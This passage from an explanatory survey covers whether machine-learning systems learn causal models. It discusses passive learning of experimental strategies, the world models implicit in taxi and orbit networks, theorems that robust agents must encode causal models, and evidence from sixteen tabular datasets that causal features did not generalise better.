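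The explanations could even compensate for completely confounded data. In one set of demonstrations, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. But the information came from whoever wrote the explanations, and if the explanations had been wrong, the agents would presumably have learned the wrong rule.

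The final test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples of a verbal version of the object task, and only two of the three properties ever mattered in these examples. Chinchilla could then solve episodes in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. Pure recitation does not easily explain this result, although the researchers had selected the examples based on how well they worked for the two familiar properties.

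Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data need not be observational, a distinction the scaling argument had blurred. The results of an experiment remain experimental when somebody else reads about them, and the internet is full of reports of experiments, from scientific articles to accounts of fixing a computer program. Pearl's barrier applies to data without interventions, but much text contains them.

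They are also explicit about what they did not show. They do not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that confounding is no longer a problem, and they expect models with active training to develop more robust causal strategies. Their graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and the agents' inputs and outputs fitted the tasks exactly. In the five-variable task, the expert also acted on experimental results that the learner could see, so the conditions for a delusion were absent. And the agent still had to experiment when it met a new graph, because watching was not enough. (Agents that design their own experiments have a section of their own.)

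### A taxi model and its map

The shorts data lack the information that a causal model needs. In other cases the data contain it, but a network may predict well without extracting it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They then tested whether the networks had recovered the street map, which is a simple causal model because it predicts where each turn leads.

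The networks did well on ordinary measures. The next turns they rated most likely were legal nearly 100% of the time, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

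They therefore used stricter tests. Two routes that end at the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. They also forced detours on the networks. When random legal turns replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's choices, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. Finally, they reconstructed a map from the journeys of their best network, which had learned from random wandering. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

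In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute what those failures mean. Inside the random-walk network, they found signals for individual intersections and for where each turn leads. To test whether the network used these signals, they changed its internal representation of its position to a different corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from the new corner, which it never did without the edit.

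On this account, the network has a good map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. When a long journey is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens and other signals interfere. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the success rate with hostile detours rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed.

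The same methods gave a very different result for the networks trained on efficient routes. In the table, the first three rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues. "Varied short routes" are shortest routes under randomly altered travel costs.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied short routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
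| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid journeys when half the turns are random | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Intersections that researchers can identify reliably from internal signals | 13% | 17% | 99.6% |
| Turns whose destination they can recover | 24% | 12% | 89% |

The networks in the last two columns have the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, so network size does not explain the difference. The random-walk data were larger, at 4.7 billion tokens (units of text) against 1.7 billion, but they also included turns that a driver heading for a destination would not take. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games recovered much more of the game's structure than one trained on championship games.

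None of these networks acted during training, so fixed data can teach the effects of actions if the data are varied enough and nothing important is hidden. Networks that copied only skilled behaviour learned a poor map. This supports the claim that imitation is brittle, and suggests that the brittleness comes more from narrow demonstrations than from learning without acting.

The training objective also affects the map a network learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map reconstructed from these networks was closer to the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random walks, the added objective raised the share of recoverable turns from 82% to 95%. Success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so the better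 map did little to improve robustness.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then turned to physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, but Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses and falls with the square of the distance. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned only to predict orbits, as Kepler did, or had also learned Newton's force.

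The researchers trained the network further on examples of the force on each planet and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A network that had already learned Newton's law should have needed few examples to get the force right. The program found Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

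Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' training data certainly covered gravity, so the researchers gave them a planet's positions and ten values of an unnamed "outcome", without revealing that it was the strength of the gravitational force. Most of the predictions for the other 440 positions were poor. All three models are now well out of date, and the test covered only five solar systems. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in 56 newer and older models that process images and text, which did reasonably well on commonsense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian quantities.

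The orbit result partly reflects how the researchers set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It never fully learned the geometry, and without distances it could not compute a force. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task with ordinary numbers as coordinates, and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up.

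What the network then learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, its internal signals encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). So an ordinary network can learn something like Newton's law from fixed data, but this one did so because the researchers built in the physical assumption that the next position depends only on the last two.

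The network that fitted ellipses also predicted better, because a long history averages out noise. This counts against the hope that training for prediction will favour the true mechanism, at least when another description of the data predicts as well or better. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would work better in situations unlike its training data.

### How the 2022 forecast has fared

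Leading developers no longer rely on the plain version of the scaling hypothesis. They follow prediction training with large-scale reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from the most capable models whether prediction alone would have been enough. The 2022 group had listed learning by acting as a possible remedy. A later essay, *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, repeated their diagnosis when larger prediction-trained models were reportedly improving less than people had hoped. It suggests that developers were scaling the wrong thing, because a model that acts needs to learn P(X|do(A)), the consequences of its own actions, as well as the patterns in a static dataset.

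Later evidence has weakened some of the group's doubts. They questioned whether GPT-3's success on mathematical word problems showed robust ability, but later models can solve far harder problems. The claim that prediction training cannot escape causal confusion without labels was also too general, because it did not account for data that record experiments. Chinchilla, which had no reinforcement learning, still applied an experimental strategy to a new case.

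But the group never forecast that progress would stop. They thought causal confusion was more likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent, so the gains in competence do not refute them. (Whether the problem is then one of capability or of alignment is a question for a later section.)

Reinforcement learning has also succeeded mostly in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can score an attempt and a failed one does little harm. Failed attempts in medicine can do far more harm, so medical models still depend mostly on records and on what people have written about them. Their developers could measure how much reinforcement learning adds by testing the same network before and after it on newly invented causal systems, like those of Lampinen and colleagues.

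## A proof that robust agents must have learned a causal model

The taxi network that coped best with detours had also recovered the most of the street map. This leaves open whether another kind of network could cope without a map. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this is impossible for one broad class of decisions. If an agent decides well after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer who knows the agent's objective can reconstruct the environment's causal model from its decisions. The proof uses only the decisions, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

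### The three theorems

The environment is a causal model. Each variable v has a probability P(v|pa) given the values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a single decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and some of the variables. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of the agent's policy.

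Richens and Everitt model distribution shifts as local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The rule can set the variable to a constant (written do(X=1), for example), move an object a fixed distance across an image, or swap yes and no. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with set probabilities. Hiding some of the agent's usual observations also counts as a shift.

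The theorems need two assumptions. The decision must not affect anything that goes on to affect the utility, which holds for labelling a photograph but not for driving a car. And the best policy must depend on the environment, since otherwise one policy would work everywhere and the agent would not need to learn anything about its surroundings. For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the following holds:

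1. Optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility.
2. If the regret is at most δ under every mixture, the decisions determine an approximate model P′, in which |P′(v|pa) − P(v|pa)| ≤ γ(δ). The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small.
3. Conversely, anyone with a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε can calculate decisions for each shift whose regret grows linearly with ε.

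The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases. For example, a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average never affects the best decision. A task with randomly chosen probabilities has no chance of being one of these exceptions.

### Reading a causal model from bets

An example with invented numbers shows how the reconstruction works. An agent bets on whether a machine will fail (Y = 1). It wins a dollar if right and loses a dollar if wrong, so it should bet on failure whenever the probability of failure is above 0.5. The machine sometimes runs hot (X = 1). An observer wants to find out whether heat causes failures, but sees only the agent's bets.

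The observer announces a mixture. With probability q, somebody will break the machine, which is do(Y=1). Otherwise somebody will make it run hot, which is do(X=1). If p stands for P(Y=1|do(X=1)), the total probability of failure is q + (1 − q)p. When q is zero, the agent bets against failure. The observer raises q until the agent switches, which happens at q = 0.25. The total probability must then be 0.5, so

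0.25 + 0.75p = 0.5, which gives p = 1/3.

The observer then repeats the procedure with a machine that somebody keeps cool, do(X=0). The agent now switches at q = 0.375, so 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5 and p = 0.2. Heating the machine raises the probability of failure from 0.2 to 1/3, so the graph has an arrow from X to Y.

The observer can also work out from the bets how often the machine runs hot, although the agent never bets on that. Suppose the observer mixes do(Y=1) with leaving the machine alone, and the agent switches at q = 2/7. The failure rate of an undisturbed machine is then 0.3. This is an average of the failure rates when hot (1/3) and cool (0.2), weighted by how often the machine is in each state, so it must run hot 75% of the time. The calculation assumes that heat and failure have no common cause. If they had one, such as the machine's age, the observer would have to include it among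 the variables and intervene on it too.

The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that an agent that can keep its utility high despite disturbances has to account for how the utility's direct causes work, what influences those causes, and so on.

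An imperfect agent gives less exact answers. If the probability of failure is P, the two bets differ in expected value by 4P − 2 dollars, so an agent whose regret can reach 10 cents may switch anywhere between P = 0.475 and P = 0.525. A switch at q = 0.25 then means that the failure rate of a hot machine is between 0.30 and 0.37, and a switch at q = 0.375 means that the rate for a cool machine is between 0.16 and 0.24. These ranges do not overlap, so the observer can still be sure of the arrow. If the regret can reach 40 cents, the ranges widen to 0.20 to 0.47 and 0.04 to 0.36. They now overlap, and the observer has to leave the arrow out. The method of Richens and Everitt likewise misses weak causal links when regret is high, but it never adds links that do not exist.

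They tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. Their simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method recovered the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow. The researchers calculated the agents' decisions from the true causal model, so the simulation tests how well the method tolerates the agents' mistakes but provides no evidence about what trained networks learn.

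### What "must have learned" means

In the theorems, an agent has learned a causal model if its policy carries the same information as one. Richens and Everitt call the two "informationally equivalent". The agent in the example doesn't have to contain a graph or perform any causal reasoning. A table that listed the right bet for every mixture would satisfy the definition, and the observer would still have to do the algebra. No real agent could store such a table, because q can take infinitely many values, so a robust agent has to calculate its decisions, but the theorems don't specify how.

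This is still more than the good regulator theorem established. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who published the theorem in 1970, proved that under their assumptions, some optimal regulator's action depends only on the state of the system, with no randomness, and they counted such a rule as a model. This is much weaker than the theorem's famous summary, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator that takes the same action in every state would count as a model, although nobody could learn anything about the system from it. Richens and Everitt rule out this case by requiring that different environments call for different decisions.

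In their setting, the agent receives a description of each shift, such as the value of q. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that can manage without a description could ignore one, so the task without descriptions requires at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to judge the patients' risks without first making random decisions to see what happens.

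The number of shifts is a more serious limitation. The betting agent has to do well at every value of q, and under interventions that few people would carry out, such as breaking the machine on purpose. A hospital that wants to use the pneumonia model when intensive care is full needs it to cope with only one shift. The model would have to reflect the death rates of patients treated at home, but could be wrong about most other causes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which is robust to fewer shifts will have learned some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. (Real datasets, where causal features have not always helped, have a section of their own.)

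### The limits of training data

The theorems imply that training cannot produce a robust agent if the data and the learner's built-in assumptions leave the relevant causal structure undecided. They do not predict that training will produce one in other cases. Suppose a program learns to predict birth rates from numbers of storks, and then has to predict them in regions where somebody has changed either the birth rate or the number of storks. The original data do not show whether storks affect births or births affect storks, so they cannot determine the new predictions. Unlabelled data from the new regions could help. If somebody changes the birth rate and the number of storks then changes as well, births must affect storks.

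This connects the work to the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which makes Pearl's barrier between seeing and doing precise. The theorem states that in almost all environments, observational data are not enough to answer every question about interventions without further assumptions. This does not show that an agent needs a causal model to cope with interventions, because the agent only has to find the best decision after each shift, which looks much easier than answering every causal question. The agent might also rely on assumptions that no causal graph expresses, and its training data might include experiments.

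The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what one can learn from a kind of data, while the theorems of Richens and Everitt concern what one can learn from an agent's behaviour, however the agent was trained. Surprisingly, an agent's best decisions are enough to answer every question about interventions on the variables that influence the utility, even questions about how hidden variables affect each other. An agent could use the same causal model to pursue any other objective over those variables, good or bad.

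### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals change, such as a robot that works in the same building every day but receives new instructions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The world model consists of the probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

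Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof again has the agent choose between two alternatives. One is to take action a in state s a certain number of times and arrive at s′ on at most k of those occasions. The other is to arrive there more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. If the action usually leads to s′, the agent should choose "more than k" until k is quite high, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability. The resulting estimate P̂ satisfies

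|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an action leads to s′ half the time, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51, or for an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible on goals of depth 101. An agent can therefore fail often and still have an accurate world model, provided its goals are long enough. The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an action leads to some state once in a thousand tries, an error of 0.01 is ten times the true probability, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about a rare accident.

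Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. The betting agent also made only one decision, but the observer could learn from it by changing its environment in known ways. In a fixed environment, only longer goals give the observer enough different tests.

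To see what happens when the assumptions fail, the researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered world models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that, at least in a very small environment, the result does not depend on agents performing well on every goal.

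Comparing the two theorems shows that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose that each state of the environment includes a number of storks and a birth rate, and that one affects the other within a single time step. The agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how its actions change the two numbers together, even if it doesn't know which one affects the other. But if somebody changes one of the numbers from outside, an agent without that knowledge cannot tell whether the other will change too. So an agent that can carry out any instruction in its usual environment may still fail when the environment changes.

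### Weaker assumptions

Later work removes several of the original restrictions. The first theorem excluded agents whose actions affect their environment, including most robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend it to these agents, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools. They also identify conditions under which the best policies for other agents in the same environment can be calculated from one robust agent's decisions.

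*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents that choose partly at random, as many do, must still learn about the world. The proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the world. For agents that do not randomise, the paper also narrows the range of goals needed to those with just two alternative sequences. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

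Cifuentes also covers environments in which the agent cannot see the full state. Even if all states look identical, a sufficiently capable agent must carry information about every transition between them. Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive, and it depends heavily on an unusual definition of success. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can wander at random until it has met the conditions, even though it cannot tell when it has. Only its first choice, between the two alternatives, requires knowledge of the probabilities. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need a model of a world whose states all look identical. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

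*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this by testing predictions about what the agent will observe. It also limits average regret instead of requiring good performance on every goal. Suppose one alternative would succeed 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse one with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best possible success rate. If its loss is at most 3%, it picks the worse alternative at most 4% of the time, so we can infer from its choices which alternative is more likely to succeed. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret must also have a memory that distinguishes histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

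These conclusions cover only differences between situations that affect at least one tested goal. The agent need not represent any others. Nayebi also shows that the recovered model can generally answer questions about interventions but not counterfactual ones. A randomised trial at the invented hospital would have the same limitation.

### When nobody announces the shift

In practice, an agent often has to find out for itself that conditions have changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that can learn about its environment only from its own experience. It considers two environments that require different actions in the same state. For example, a delivery robot might reach a door that it has to push in one building and pull in another. If the robot performs nearly optimally in both buildings, its memory must differ between them when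 it reaches the door.

Meeting this requirement takes much less than a causal model. The robot's memory could hold a single bit, "push" or "pull", with no information about hinges. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can decode the local effects of actions from memory only if the memory also contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of additional goals. They design these goals to test predictions one step ahead. An agent with a narrow set of goals could meet the first requirement but not the second.

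*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) instead starts from a causal model. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a task in which the agent sees only part of the state.) The method treats possible shifts as interventions on the model. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. The paper proves that for tasks of limited length, the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on still holds when the shift is uncertain. So a causal model can help with a shift the agent hasn't been told about, provided that the agent has the right model and has considered the right kinds of shift.

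### Agents that understand only part of their world

The strongest theorems assume good performance on every goal up to some depth, which is hard to achieve because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 successive subgoals does only about 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for deterministic agents whose action depends only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent of this kind has a higher failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

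Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They construct goals for which the best possible success rate depends only on the probability P of that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With n = 20, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, this is about 0.04. The method suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, because the agent's ignorance about other parts of the site does not matter. But the certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so an examiner can only use it to audit an agent on steps the examiner already understands.

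### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

The reconstruction in all these theorems requires many tests, across either environments or goals. Developers usually observe a system in far fewer conditions before release. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much those observations reveal about the system's behaviour elsewhere. They assume that the system uses an internal causal model to make decisions, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where developers observe it.

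In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree exactly on how each treatment affects both blood pressure and recovery in the original patients. For the new patients, they imply the following success rates:

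| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose B if its internal model matched the first and A if it matched the second. Nobody could tell which by watching it treat the original patients, however many there were. The causal hierarchy theorem applies here to the AI's internal model, because observers who see only one environment cannot work out what the model implies about an intervention on blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers also cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its decisions fair or harmful.

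Observers can sometimes still rule out a decision in advance. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for this, which compares the worst result one decision could have after the shift with the best result another could have, given everything observed so far. The condition is easier to meet when the shift imposes a value that was common in the original data. If most of the original patients had had the blood pressure that the second drug produces, their results would have narrowed the possibilities. Observers can therefore rule out the least in situations they have rarely seen.

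## Sixteen datasets on which causal features did not generalise better

The theorems cover agents that cope with every change in a large class. A deployed model often faces a single change, such as a move from one region's records to another's, and the theorems don't establish whether causal knowledge helps with that. If causal relationships hold everywhere while other correlations vary, a model given only the causes of an outcome should do better in a new place than a model given all the available features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this simple argument on sixteen real datasets in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* The causal model was not more accurate in the new place on any of them.

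The datasets are tables, mostly with one row per person, and each task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone has diabetes, votes in a presidential election or dies in hospital. Each dataset is divided into domains, and models are trained on some domains and tested on others. For example, models of income are trained on data from other parts of the United States and tested on New England, and models of unemployment are trained on people with at least a high school diploma and tested on people without one.

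### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider set, "arguably causal", adds features that may be both cause and effect, and features that plausibly affect the outcome. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome. For diabetes, where the domains are racial groups, the 25 features fell out as follows:

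| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set (13) | income, body weight, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal (6) | high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, a recent cholesterol check, health insurance |
| Other (2) | state, year of the survey |

Body weight shows why the wider set is needed. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.

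The strict lists had only 4 to 20 features. For deaths in hospital, the strict list had five of the 7,491 available features (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight), which are poor indicators of how ill a patient is.

### All features against causal features

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, and chose the settings that did best on held-out data from the original domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. On all sixteen tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the original and the new domains, to within the margin of error. The arguably causal set came next and the strict causal set last. On seven tasks, models with the strict set did little more than give the more common answer every time.

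On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new domain with all features than with the strict set of causal features. The strict set had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, because its model always predicted the more common outcome.

The choice of features affected accuracy in the new domain much more on some datasets than on others. Accuracy ranged from roughly 82% to 84% on diabetes and from about 60% to 80% on income.

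Some features must have been sorted wrongly, so Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features on each of fourteen tasks. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. The exception was in predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly in an online learning program, with different schools as domains. Models did better in new schools without the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

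The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had them. For unemployment, the anti-causal features were the weeks worked in the past year, the usual weekly hours, and whether the person worked last week. Used alone, anti-causal features predicted no better in the original domains than always giving the same answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

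### Invariant risk minimisation

Nobody can sort the pixels of a photograph into causes and effects by hand. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 as a way to find stable features automatically, by comparing several training environments. One part of the model, φ, turns the input into a set of features, and a final classifier, w, makes the prediction from them. Training solves

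minimise Σ R^e(w∘φ) over the environments e, subject to w being the best classifier for φ in every e,

where R^e is the average error in environment e. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a hospital that takes sharper chest X-rays of its high-risk patients. Sharpness then predicts pneumonia in that hospital but not in another one. No single classifier that relies on sharpness is the best in both, so the constraint should push the model to ignore it and use the anatomy.

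IRM has a poor record outside such examples. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it on image datasets with other methods designed for new domains. According to Nastl and Hardt, none systematically beat ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average error. Nastl and Hardt ran IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training domains, and none of the five improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. On three of the tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked causal sets. IRM may have found the same causes or just been a weak predictor.

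Programs that try to recover the causal graph from the data did no better. The best known, the PC algorithm, returned any causes on only four of fourteen tasks. It included the number of weeks worked among the causes of unemployment, though this is more plausibly an effect.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for results like these. First, the training domains usually don't differ in enough ways to reveal which features are stable. In Fokoué's example, training on two hospitals that both took sharper pictures of sicker patients would not lead IRM to drop sharpness. Second, even a correct set of stable features may predict weakly in the place where people want to use the model.

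Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compared five methods on eight of the same datasets. Average accuracy in the new domains was as follows:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
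| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors across domains) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

These figures average over five random settings for each method, so they may understate what IRM and VREx can do with careful tuning. The strict causal set does clearly worse with every method, but the arguably causal set does slightly better than the full set of features with three of the five. So the evidence against using only the few features that are certain to be causes is strong, but the evidence that clearly non-causal features help is much weaker.

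### When the causal predictor wins

The theoretical case for causal predictors is a guarantee about the worst case. Suppose that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, that these causes always produce the outcome in the same way, and that the features themselves may change by any amount. Then the predictor based on the causes solves

minimise over θ: sup_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))],

where sup_Q stands for the worst distribution Q that interventions on the features can create. Nastl and Hardt accept this result. They dispute only that datasets like theirs meet its assumptions.

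A small example shows what the guarantee is worth. Suppose that X causes Y and Y causes W, as when exposure to a toxin causes an illness and the illness raises a blood reading:

Y = X + noise, W = Y + noise,

where each noise term is independent and has variance 1. The causal predictor of Y is X itself, and its mean squared error is 1. With W available as well, the best predictor is the average (X + W)/2. Its error is half the difference between the two noise terms, which has variance 0.5. The effect of the illness carries information that the cause lacks, so using it halves the error.

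Now a new laboratory's instrument reads c too high. The causal predictor ignores W, so its error stays at 1. The other predictor is off by an extra c/2, and its error becomes

0.5 + c²/4.

At c = 1 this error is 0.75, still lower than the causal predictor's. The two errors are equal when c² = 2, so the causal predictor has the lower error only when c exceeds about 1.41. At c = 4, the error of the predictor that uses W is 4.5. This error grows without limit as c does, so the causal predictor is the best choice against arbitrarily large interventions.

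If the shift is limited, the causal predictor never has the lowest worst-case error. When W has weight a and X has weight 1 − a, the error is (1 − a)² + a²(1 + c²). If c lies between −C and C, the safest weight is a = 1/(2 + C²), and the worst error is (1 + C²)/(2 + C²). This is always below 1, the causal predictor's error (a = 0). For C = 2, the safest weight is 1/6 and the worst error is 0.83. The safest weight shrinks towards zero as C rises, but reaches zero only if the shift has no limit.

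Nastl and Hardt ran simulations with a larger graph, in which they shifted causes, effects, confounders or the outcome by varying amounts. Using all features gave the best accuracy except when only the effects of the outcome shifted, and shifted strongly, in which case the causal features were more accurate. None of this conflicts with Richens and Everitt's theorem, since each of the sixteen tasks has only one shift.

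Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why ordinary training does well. Two domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, with the same outcome rate for each kind. The best prediction for each kind in one domain is then also the best in the other, and knowing more about each person only helps.

### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the sixteen tasks did not fairly test the theory. For the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between domains. The relationship changed most for many of the supposed causes, including race and place of birth in the income dataset, and age and difficulties with sight or memory in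 the public health insurance dataset. It hardly changed for many non-causal features. Under those conditions the full model should predict better, because it includes stable features that the causal model leaves out.

Machlanski and colleagues suggest two possible explanations: the features were sorted incorrectly, or unmeasured confounders affect both the features and the outcome. A causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same only when all its inputs are included, and surveys rarely record them all. Nastl and Hardt would not be surprised by either explanation, and they add that many causal effects are local. For example, smaller classes appear to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

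To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s was still 1 in the test, the model with all features did better. When s became −1, so that every correlation with r reversed, the model with x alone did better. But the equation produces y from r in exactly the same way as from x, so nothing except the label makes r non-causal. The experiment shows that stable features beat features whose effect reverses, which would be true whatever caused what.

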